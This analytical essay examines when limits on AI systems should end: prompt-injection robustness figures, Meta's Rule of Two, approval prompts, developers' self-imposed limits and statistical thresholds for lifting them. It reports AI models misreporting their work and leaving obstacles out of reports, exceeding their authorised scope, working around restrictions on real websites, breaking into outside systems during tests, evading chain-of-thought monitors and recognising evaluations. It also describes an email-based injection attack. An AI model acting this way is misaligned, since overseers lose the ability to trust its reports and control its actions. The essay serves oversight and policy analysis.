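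Prompt injection looks closest to solved in browsers, but the September test doesn't establish that it is. The Decoder raised the possibility in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, after an earlier model also scored 0%, across 129 browser scenarios. However, testers had developed the attacks in the September test against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks designed for the current system might do better, as the newer attacker did in coding. The sample is also small. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 3%.

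Resistance to these attacks has still improved a lot. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attempt to attack Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 scenarios, or 14%, though the attacker may have changed between the two tests.

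Progress is uneven, however. Researchers whose analysis Simula summarises found that the ability of Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards to block prompt injection had declined, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed similar declines. In the September browser test, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Fable 5.1 when neither had safeguards. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card. A company choosing an agent now would need the newer figures.

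The gap between developers is even larger. In Gray Swan's contest-based test, the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. For most other companies' models, the figure was between 24% and 53%. A regulator who lifted a rule on all agents because of Anthropic's results would also lift it for those models.

### Meta's Rule of Two

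Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, is guidance for developers that takes the flaw as given. It identifies three properties an agent can have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An unsupervised agent may have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them. A new session starts without the earlier text in the model's context, so hostile text from one session can't influence the next unless the agent reads it again.

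The limit exists because the most damaging attacks need all three properties. Hostile text must reach the model, and the agent must have access to something valuable and be able to send it out or alter it. If any one of these is missing, the attack fails even if the model is completely fooled. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which nobody can guarantee.

Meta gives the example of an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can succeed. Its developer can remove any one of them, and each choice has a different drawback.

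| Property removed | What the developer changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Email-Bot reads only messages from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | It works in a test environment with no private data | Help with the real inbox |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Automatic replies to everyone else |

Removing property A is less secure than it looks, because a trusted friend can forward a hostile email or lose control of their account. Removing property C is usually the best choice for email, since the assistant can still read everything and draft replies. But the developer has to block every way the assistant could send data out. In Meta's example, a travel assistant may not open web addresses that it has written itself, because a request for a web page can also carry private data to whoever runs the site.

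An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it might search the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. It must not regain that ability until a new session starts, because any hostile text it picked up on the web is still in its context.

The rule covers only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. For example, a hijacked agent with two properties can still give its user a false summary. Meta also says the rule doesn't protect against hallucinations or an agent's own mistakes.

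The rule applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Restrictions of this kind don't usually include a condition for lifting them. Tying the condition to the flaw itself is a good choice, because a fixed end date would pass whether or not anyone had made progress. But Meta doesn't define "reliably", choose a test or name anyone to judge the result. A developer could cite Fable 5.1's perfect browser score as evidence that the condition is met, even though attacks succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios despite the probes.

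The critic has the better argument about coding agents. Browsing agents might meet the condition sooner, and it would make sense to lift the rule for one kind of task at a time, as California opens roads to driverless cars in stages. The tests would need new attacks aimed at the current system, and someone other than the developer should choose those attacks.

### Asking a person first

Atlas is designed to get the user's approval before it completes a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise*, discusses which actions should need approval. In one example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription is about to lapse. It might renew the subscription, since the supplier and the amount are within its limits. But renewal means signing a contract, which is outside the agent's task, so a person should have to approve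 it. This check is useful even without an attacker, because models have also gone beyond their instructions in tests.

The main weakness of approval is that people may click "yes" without reading, which Meta acknowledges. If an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user will see a bad request about once every 200 days, after thousands of harmless ones. Few people would read carefully by then. In the automation bias experiment described earlier, people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when it took extra effort, and reading a permission request properly takes effort too. But the experiment didn't involve agents, so it can't show how many bad requests people would approve.

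Requests for approval should therefore be rare and specific. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect and the destination instead of just the name of a familiar service. Most people would stop at "Send your tax return to an address you have never written to?", but "Allow email?" gives them almost no information. Approval also has to come early enough, because an agent whose outgoing message is blocked has still read the private records and may have another way to send them.

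Another approach is to have the user watch the agent work. Fortune (2025) describes Atlas's "Watch Mode", which is meant to keep users aware and in control when the agent operates on sensitive sites. This may suit a bank transfer, but a user who has to supervise every step could often do the job themselves. Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want, such as agents that work in the background, are hard to combine with human approval.

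Anthropic relies partly on software for this job. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the default setting is now "auto mode", which combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Repetition doesn't make the classifier less accurate, but attackers can look for ways to fool it. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. How much the second layer helps depends on whether both miss the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, and 10% when they miss the same ones.

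### Keeping agents away from accounts and websites

Atlas also has a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. OpenAI recommends it whenever a task doesn't require logging in. In Meta's terms, logged-out mode removes most of property B. A hostile page can still mislead the agent, but the agent can't open the user's email or bank account. This protects the user better than a confirmation box because it works even if neither the model nor the user detects the attack. Anything private the user types into the request is still exposed.

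Working logged out limits an agent more on some tasks than on others. It can still compare flight prices, but it can't use the traveller's loyalty points or change an existing booking. For tasks that require an account, OpenAI suggests that users log in only to the sites the agent needs. It also advises them to give narrow instructions, because hostile text can more easily steer an agent that has been told to deal with a whole inbox however it sees fit.

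Developers can also block whole categories of website. When Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension for Claude in August 2025, it blocked sites offering financial services, adult content and pirated content. These blocks are easy to enforce because software can check a web address much more reliably than it can recognise hostile text. Blocking banking sites directly protects users' money, but it does less to keep hostile text away from the agent, because attackers can post reviews or comments on ordinary sites. Category blocks also leave a serious gap if they omit webmail, because anyone who controls a user's email can reset the passwords for many of that user's other accounts.

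### Bans, and staff who ignore them

An employer can go further and ban agents altogether, and a government can do the same for its own staff and devices. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. A ban may be sensible for an organisation with very sensitive data, and is consistent with David C's advice not to use language models where the remaining risk is intolerable. But it also rules out tasks that would satisfy the Rule of Two, such as research done while logged out.

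Staff may also use banned tools. OpenAI's guide warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards "less governed alternatives". OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells agents, and the guide gives no figures for how often this happens. It is still plausible, and an employee who pastes company documents into a personal account takes them outside the employer's permission limits and logs.

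A ban can reduce or increase risk, depending on how many people ignore it and how much riskier their use becomes. At a company where 600 people would use an approved agent with limited permissions, a ban might leave 60 people secretly using personal agents. The ban then reduces the total risk only if each secret user is less than ten times as risky as an approved one. Employers can estimate the number of secret users from network records, at least on company devices, and should do so before assuming a ban has worked.

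A company could end a ban gradually by starting with an agent that has few permissions and a clearly defined job. OpenAI's guide suggests expanding an agent's capabilities as evidence grows that its limits work. The company would test the limits by planting hostile instructions in realistic tasks and checking whether the limits prevented harm even when the model followed them. An agent could pass that test and gain more permissions even if prompt injection remained unsolved.

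## Limits that AI developers place on their own models

An AI developer can withhold a model from everybody, while a company that buys an AI agent can limit only the copies its own staff use. The developer can also act before any court or regulator knows that something is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits of this kind in 2026, citing flaws in their own models or safeguards.

### Anthropic's refusal to power autonomous weapons

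By early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Claude and wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

In a statement on February 26, Anthropic said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It didn't object to such weapons in principle, and accepted that they might prove critical for national defence. Its objection to mass domestic surveillance doesn't depend on how reliable the models are. In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, chief executive Dario Amodei called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

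The statement therefore implies that Claude would have to become more reliable, and the weapons would need proper oversight, before Anthropic lifted its limit on weapons. It doesn't explain how reliable a model would have to be. Anthropic offered to work with the department on research into reliability, but the department did not accept.

The answer depends heavily on how many objects a weapon scans. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. If it finds 19 of those and misidentifies 0.1% of civilian vehicles as military, it will attack about ten civilian vehicles, roughly a third of everything it hits. Soldiers make mistakes too, so a fair standard would compare the weapon with the people it replaces, in the same conditions.

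The Pentagon already had its own rule for these weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. People often assume that it requires a human to approve every attack, but the January 2023 version does not. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might satisfy this by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive's main requirements are practical:

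- The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions, and test it again after software changes.
- The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that its operators intended, or else stop or ask them for further input.
- Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

The third requirement, senior review, doesn't apply to weapons that defend a staffed base or ship against sudden attacks, such as incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can waive it for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without an act of Congress.

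The directive would have let the Pentagon approve a weapon that ran on Claude if it passed the required tests and reviews, but under Anthropic's limit the Pentagon could not use the weapon until Anthropic was satisfied too. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. If both statements were sincere, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide than about the weapons themselves.

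Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a security risk and to force it to drop the exceptions. In a reply quoted by TechRadar, Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because Hegseth was calling the company a danger while treating Claude as essential to national security. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricts military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

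Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Under the two orders, the company could work with civilian agencies but could not get Pentagon contracts. Both orders were preliminary, and neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to use in a weapon.

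OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The contract language it published allows all lawful uses but bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. It also cites the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09. This limit loosens if the Pentagon loosens its policy, whereas Anthropic's limit depends on what the model can do.

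The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should set military policy. But Anthropic declined to supply its product for a job it thought the product would do badly, and customers usually want to be told when that is the case. If a supplier loses its contracts because it admits a flaw, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about theirs.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

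OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and able to do more complex tasks with less human help. The headline of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's explanation.

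The flaw was misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intends. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope of what the user had authorised and one on reporting what it had done during a task.

Exceeding authority and leaving things out of reports both matter more as people supervise models less. Someone who approves each step will notice if an agent edits the wrong file, but someone who leaves it working overnight sees only its report in the morning. An agent that does both is therefore much harder to catch than one that does either alone.

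The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a fairly high standard by OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI had described it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI never announced a condition under which GPT-6.1 Astra could return. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after shelving the earlier model, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects.

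It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed the two failings. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, has a section on "Blocker Deception". In an invented example of the problem, a user asks an agent to repair a payment program. The agent can't reach the test database, so it writes the repair without running it and reports that the job is finished.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card's main findings. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those of agents' work, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This suggests that OpenAI mostly fixed the first failing, exceeding authorised scope. The second, inaccurate reporting, was still worse than in GPT-6 Astra, at least on that measure.

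Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report by the technology site The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline doesn't specify what OpenAI was comparing it with, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model is. The starting rate matters too, because a rise from 0.5% to 1% would be a nuisance, while a rise from 20% to 40% would make the model's reports on its work nearly useless.

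The highlights that Mowshowitz relays compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so they don't show whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September. OpenAI may have found GPT-6.2 Astra much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra and judged the remaining gap acceptable, or it may have accepted a weakness like one it had rejected in September. Publishing both models' scores would show which.

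A rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one has the advantage of needing no agreed error rate, but it can let safety fall behind. If both models misreport one task in 100, but people give the newer one ten times as many tasks, they will receive ten times as many false reports even though the newer model met the rule. Mowshowitz similarly argues that steady scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenges are getting harder and models' test results more misleading.

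The same system card supports the second part of that claim. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test can behave better during it than in real use, in which case its score overstates its safety. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI therefore released the replacement based partly on tests that had become harder to trust. Mowshowitz accepts, however, that monitors could still catch some sabotage or escape attempts when they see both the model's reasoning and its actions.

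OpenAI did not hold back the whole 6.1 generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and lists tests of whether it respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. Judging each model separately makes sense, since a flaw in one doesn't show that another has it.

### Anthropic takes its tests offline

Testing a model can cause harm if the test is connected to the real world. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access.

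To test the charitable explanation that the models believed their instructions, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. However, the models kept to the exercises they had been set, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

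Anthropic first relied on better monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent evaluations. Among the models run inside its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), it found none that had broken out to reach outside systems. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though they did not compromise any outside system.

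On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

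A classifier that looks for escapes is poorly suited to catching this kind of mistake. A model with permission to use the web hasn't escaped when it fills in a form on a public site, and its request looks much like any other. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This is a good stopgap because, like the logged-out mode in OpenAI's browser, it works even if neither the model nor a monitor detects a mistake. Waymo similarly kept its cars off freeways while it worked on how they handled closed lanes.

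But the suspension applies only to evaluations. It doesn't cover staff using Claude for their own work, which is when some of the unintended actions happened, and customers can still send Claude to real websites. The July mistake involved an ordinary web form, which customers' agents also fill in. Anthropic could reasonably reply that evaluations carry more risk per task than ordinary work because they deliberately put models under pressure.

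The tests will also become less realistic. An imitation website has fewer surprises than a real one, and a model may detect that the site is fake. Anthropic would then learn less about how Claude behaves on the real web, which it needs to know before reconnecting. Waymo avoided a similar problem in California because it can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The nearest equivalent for Claude would be a few live tests in which a person approves anything the model submits. Letting the model read pages but not fill in forms would take less work, though page requests can still leak data.

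Anthropic decides when to reconnect its tests. A promising result from the monitors wouldn't be enough on its own, because the monitors depend on recognising bad behaviour and the July tip went unnoticed for two months. The company could measure the flaw directly by placing restrictions on imitation sites and counting how often Claude stops when it encounters one.

### A pause on releases and a delay in training

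On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These filters detect and block requests for help with things like cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because the flaw is in the filters, the pause could end without any change to the models.

"Until the filters improve" is a vague condition unless Anthropic specifies how it will measure improvement. As with face recognition thresholds, a developer can let fewer dangerous requests through by blocking more legitimate ones, so a usable condition would limit both kinds of error. It would also have to cover side effects. In Anthropic's September test, for example, a misuse filter sent requests to an older model that was easier to hijack through prompt injection.

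The pause applies only to new models, so existing ones stay on sale with the filters they have. The word "general" also leaves room for Anthropic to give a new model to selected customers, whom it can vet and watch more closely. That could be a sensible way to keep some of the benefits if the filters are the only problem, since a hospital or security firm is less likely than an anonymous user to ask for help with an attack.

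OpenAI faced a milder version of the same problem in November and still released its model. According to the highlights in Mowshowitz's review, GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper counterpart had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly solved the problem. Competitors can thus disagree within the same month about whether a model is good enough to release. The two companies' filters and models differ, so neither decision was necessarily wrong.

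Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, by at least six weeks, because it decided they required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted the time mainly to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Amodei says no incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the delay.

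Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, it would use up nearly half the lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

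Amodei's statement and the forecasters' estimate can both be true, because Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up relative to its rivals, while the forecasters are estimating when anyone will have dangerous capabilities. Other companies keep training in the meantime. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research and can use some of what it learns to catch up in January.

The forecast is a strong reason not to assume the delay slows AI down by six weeks. It is less useful for judging whether the delay was worthwhile, because the stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic uses the time to fix a security flaw that could have let someone steal its next model, the benefit could be large even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. If the safeguards have barely changed by January, the company will have given up part of its lead for very little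 benefit.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. This gives its staff time to find serious problems before the model helps build its successors. The wait may be too short to find a flaw that the model conceals, but it is a small burden, and the company calls it an experiment.

### What outsiders can check

The companies' limits differ greatly in how much anyone else can see.

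| Limit | Visible from outside | Visible only with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| No fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic's public statements | How the military uses Claude on secret systems, which Anthropic may not see either |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | It is not on sale | Its test scores, and whether staff use it |
| Evaluations offline | Almost nothing | Whether any test still has live access |
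| General release paused | No new frontier model is on sale | How well the filters work |
| Training delayed | Almost nothing | Whether pretraining has begun, and what has improved |

Even when outsiders can see that a limit is in force, they usually can't tell whether the reason for it still applies. When Anthropic releases its next model, for example, they won't know from the release whether the filters improved or the company decided to stop waiting for better ones.

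Outside testers can answer that kind of question if the developer gives them access early enough. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, describes one such case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access to the model on October 26 and reported its first findings four days later. It tested the model with the system's biological filters switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse dangerous requests. The model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models tested in the same way had usually refused them. OpenAI then supplied a new version, which refused every request on that test.

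With all the filters on, the model had consistently refused those requests, so customers might never have been exposed to the weakness. But a developer that relies on several layers needs to know when one of them has almost stopped working. SecureBio found the weakness, and its final report reached OpenAI on November 13, four days before the launch. The decision to release the model stayed with OpenAI.

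A broader claim, such as "the risk from this company's models is low", is much harder to check than a single safeguard. The evaluation group METR tried to check such a claim in October 2026, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

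This argument weakens as models become more capable, because it depends on the model being unable to do much damage. A conclusion based on strong safeguards might have carried over to a somewhat more capable model. Better performance gradually removes the reason for a rule about fabricated citations, but here it removes the reason to consider the risk low. Anthropic has released more capable models since July, so anyone citing METR's agreement would need to check whether the argument still holds for those models.

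METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A company could use those methods honestly, find nothing, and lift a limit that it should have kept.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how monitors fail could help an attacker or teach a future model to evade them. But people who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and without METR they would have had no way to find out.

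As a remedy, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic voluntarily committed to this earlier in the autumn and has since begun working with some. Such evaluators could check nearly everything in the last column of the table except the military's use of Claude. How much the public gains would depend on whether evaluators may publish a disagreement without the company's consent and whether the company can replace those who disagree.

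### Should developers judge themselves?

The best argument for self-imposed limits is that developers can act quickly. OpenAI cancelled a model weeks before its planned launch, when nobody outside the company could have known enough to order the cancellation. The EU, by contrast, has postponed its requirements for listed high-risk uses until December 2027. A flaw that appears in one model and disappears in the next could come and go several times before a law addressed it.

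Developers also know things that regulators don't. Anthropic, for example, found the unintended actions on government websites in its own records. Because a developer knows where the failures occurred, it can set an unusually precise limit, such as disconnecting its evaluations but not its products.

Amodei also argues for a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Publishing safety methods is also meant to help, because competitors can copy them. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with some pressure of this kind, as is the statement in its *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But OpenAI also had plenty of its own reasons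 to avoid releasing a deceptive agent.

Competitive pressure can also discourage self-restraint, as Amodei acknowledges. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. This makes self-restraint hardest to sustain when it most threatens the company's position. A company that is three months ahead can accept a six-week delay and keep its lead, but the same delay would put it behind if it were only a month ahead. As the Pentagon dispute shows, a customer that dislikes one supplier's limit can also often sign with another.

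Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He is probably sincere, but this leaves the decision with people whose company depends on concluding that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who starts from that belief may need a great deal of evidence to give it up.

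Even an honest developer can be too generous in judging whether it has met its own condition for lifting a limit. Suppose a company runs ten versions of a safety test, each of which an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Staff who want to launch will naturally find the passing test persuasive. Naming the test and the passing score in advance removes most of the freedom to pick a favorable result, but none of the 2026 limits was published with both.

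Anthropic holds that voluntary limits are not enough. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented the November essay as the second part of one in September that called for slower AI development. The November essay proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. Such laws would benefit Anthropic commercially, because its rivals would have to take on burdens that it has already accepted. They would also fix the main weakness of its voluntary limits, that Anthropic can lift any of them whenever it likes.

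## How to decide when a restriction should end

Neither Anthropic's voluntary limits nor California's freeway bar on Waymo specifies how rare a failure must become before the restriction ends. Setting that threshold requires weighing the system's value against the harm its flaw does. The next step is to work out how much testing would show that failures are rare enough.

### A simple decision rule

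Permit a use when

B > p(1 − c)L + k

- B is the benefit of one use, compared with what people would do without the system.
- p is the rate of the flaw, the probability that one use produces an error.
- c is the share of errors that someone catches before they do harm.
- L is the loss from an uncaught error.
- k is the cost of checking one use.

B, L and k have to be in the same unit, such as dollars. The term p(1 − c)L is the average harm per use from errors that nobody catches.

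Suppose an insurer wants software to draft letters to its customers. Each letter saves $3 of staff time and costs $0.50 to check. Serious mistakes appear in 2% of letters, and each one that reaches a customer costs $1,000. If checkers catch 90% of the mistakes, the expected cost per letter is 0.02 × 0.1 × $1,000 + $0.50 = $2.50. That is less than the $3 saved, so the insurer can use the software. If they catch only half, the expected cost is $10.50 and the insurer can't use it. The insurer breaks even when checkers catch 87.5% of the mistakes.

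A better model can make the result worse if people stop paying attention. Suppose the error rate halves to 1%, but checkers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 50% of them instead of 90%. The right side rises from 2.5 to 5.5, so the insurer should stop using the new model despite its lower error rate. Anyone who wants to lift a restriction because p has fallen should therefore measure c again too.

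The check can also end at a different time from the restriction on use. Checking is worth its cost as long as pcL is greater than k. With a 90% catch rate, that holds until the error rate falls below about one in 1,800. When the error rate is between that level and 2.5%, the insurer should use the software and keep checking its letters.

### What the rule leaves out

The insurer gets the $3, and its customers may bear most of the $1,000, but the formula adds the two together as if they belonged to one person. Court sanctions for invented citations partly correct this by shifting some of the loss to the lawyer who decided whether to check. A rejected job applicant who never learns of the software's error can't shift the loss to anyone.

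The value of p can also differ between groups, which an average doesn't show. The British face recognition software, for example, produced far more false positives for Black women than for white women. A regulator should run the calculation separately for each group. Otherwise, a benefit to most people could outweigh a serious harm that falls almost entirely on a few.

Irreversible harm needs separate treatment because the formula counts one loss of $1 million the same as a thousand losses of $1,000. The insurer can refund a customer, and it can stop using the software if mistakes are more common than expected. Nobody can undo a death, and after a large enough disaster people may have no chance to use what they learned. For such harms, it makes sense to demand a lower error rate than the formula gives.

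The formula doesn't account for rights. A rights-based objection to police scanning a protest doesn't depend on L, but a large enough B would override it whatever L was. Lawmakers should first decide which uses are unacceptable even when the system works, and apply the formula only to the rest.

### How much testing shows that a failure is rare

A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the 95% upper limit, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons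 who have treated more than 30 patients without a particular disaster.

To show that a model invents no more than 0.2% of its citations, a court would need to check 3/0.002 = 1,500 citations and find none invented. Testing the insurer's software would take fewer trials.

| Checking | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, costs $0.50 | 2.5% | 120 |
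| Catches 50%, costs $0.50 | 0.5% | 600 |
| None | 0.3% | 1,000 |

Good checking therefore reduces both the harm and the testing needed. But the insurer must also show that the checking works, for example by planting about 30 mistakes and confirming that the checkers catch them all.

A test that allows no failures will reject many good systems. A model that invents 0.1% of its citations, half the court's limit of 0.2%, has only a 22% chance of producing 1,500 citations without inventing one. A test of 8,500 citations that allowed up to ten errors would be just as likely to fail a model at the limit, but would pass the better model about three-quarters of the time. Longer tests mostly benefit developers with good products, so it's reasonable to ask them to pay for the extra testing.

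*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises 3/n as pessimistic and warns that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several probabilities. If a tester multiplies the upper limit for a model's error rate by the upper limit for the share its checkers miss, the result assumes that both tests happened to understate the true rates. The criticism is fair if the aim is a best estimate of the risk. A regulator deciding whether to lift a safety rule may want some pessimism, but should apply it only once, preferably by testing the model and its checkers together.

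The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Checking 1,500 citations from 75 briefs on the same subject provides much less evidence than checking one citation from each of 1,500 briefs, because errors cluster by subject. The formula is of little use for assessing prompt injection, because attackers don't pick their inputs at random.

### Why driving takes so many miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

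Self-driving cars that are better than human drivers will still kill someone eventually, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles the cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety when failures occur.

| What a company wants to show | Miles, judged by deaths | Miles, judged by reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
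| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row assumes a test that would detect a real improvement of that size four times out of five. Detecting smaller improvements would take many more miles, such as 215 billion for a 5% reduction in deaths.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so injury rates can be measured much sooner. Waymo's 270 million miles provide a good deal of evidence about injuries, but fall just short of what even the easiest test for deaths requires. A regulator can reasonably use injuries as a guide to deaths, but deaths might not fall when injuries do, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail badly at high speed.

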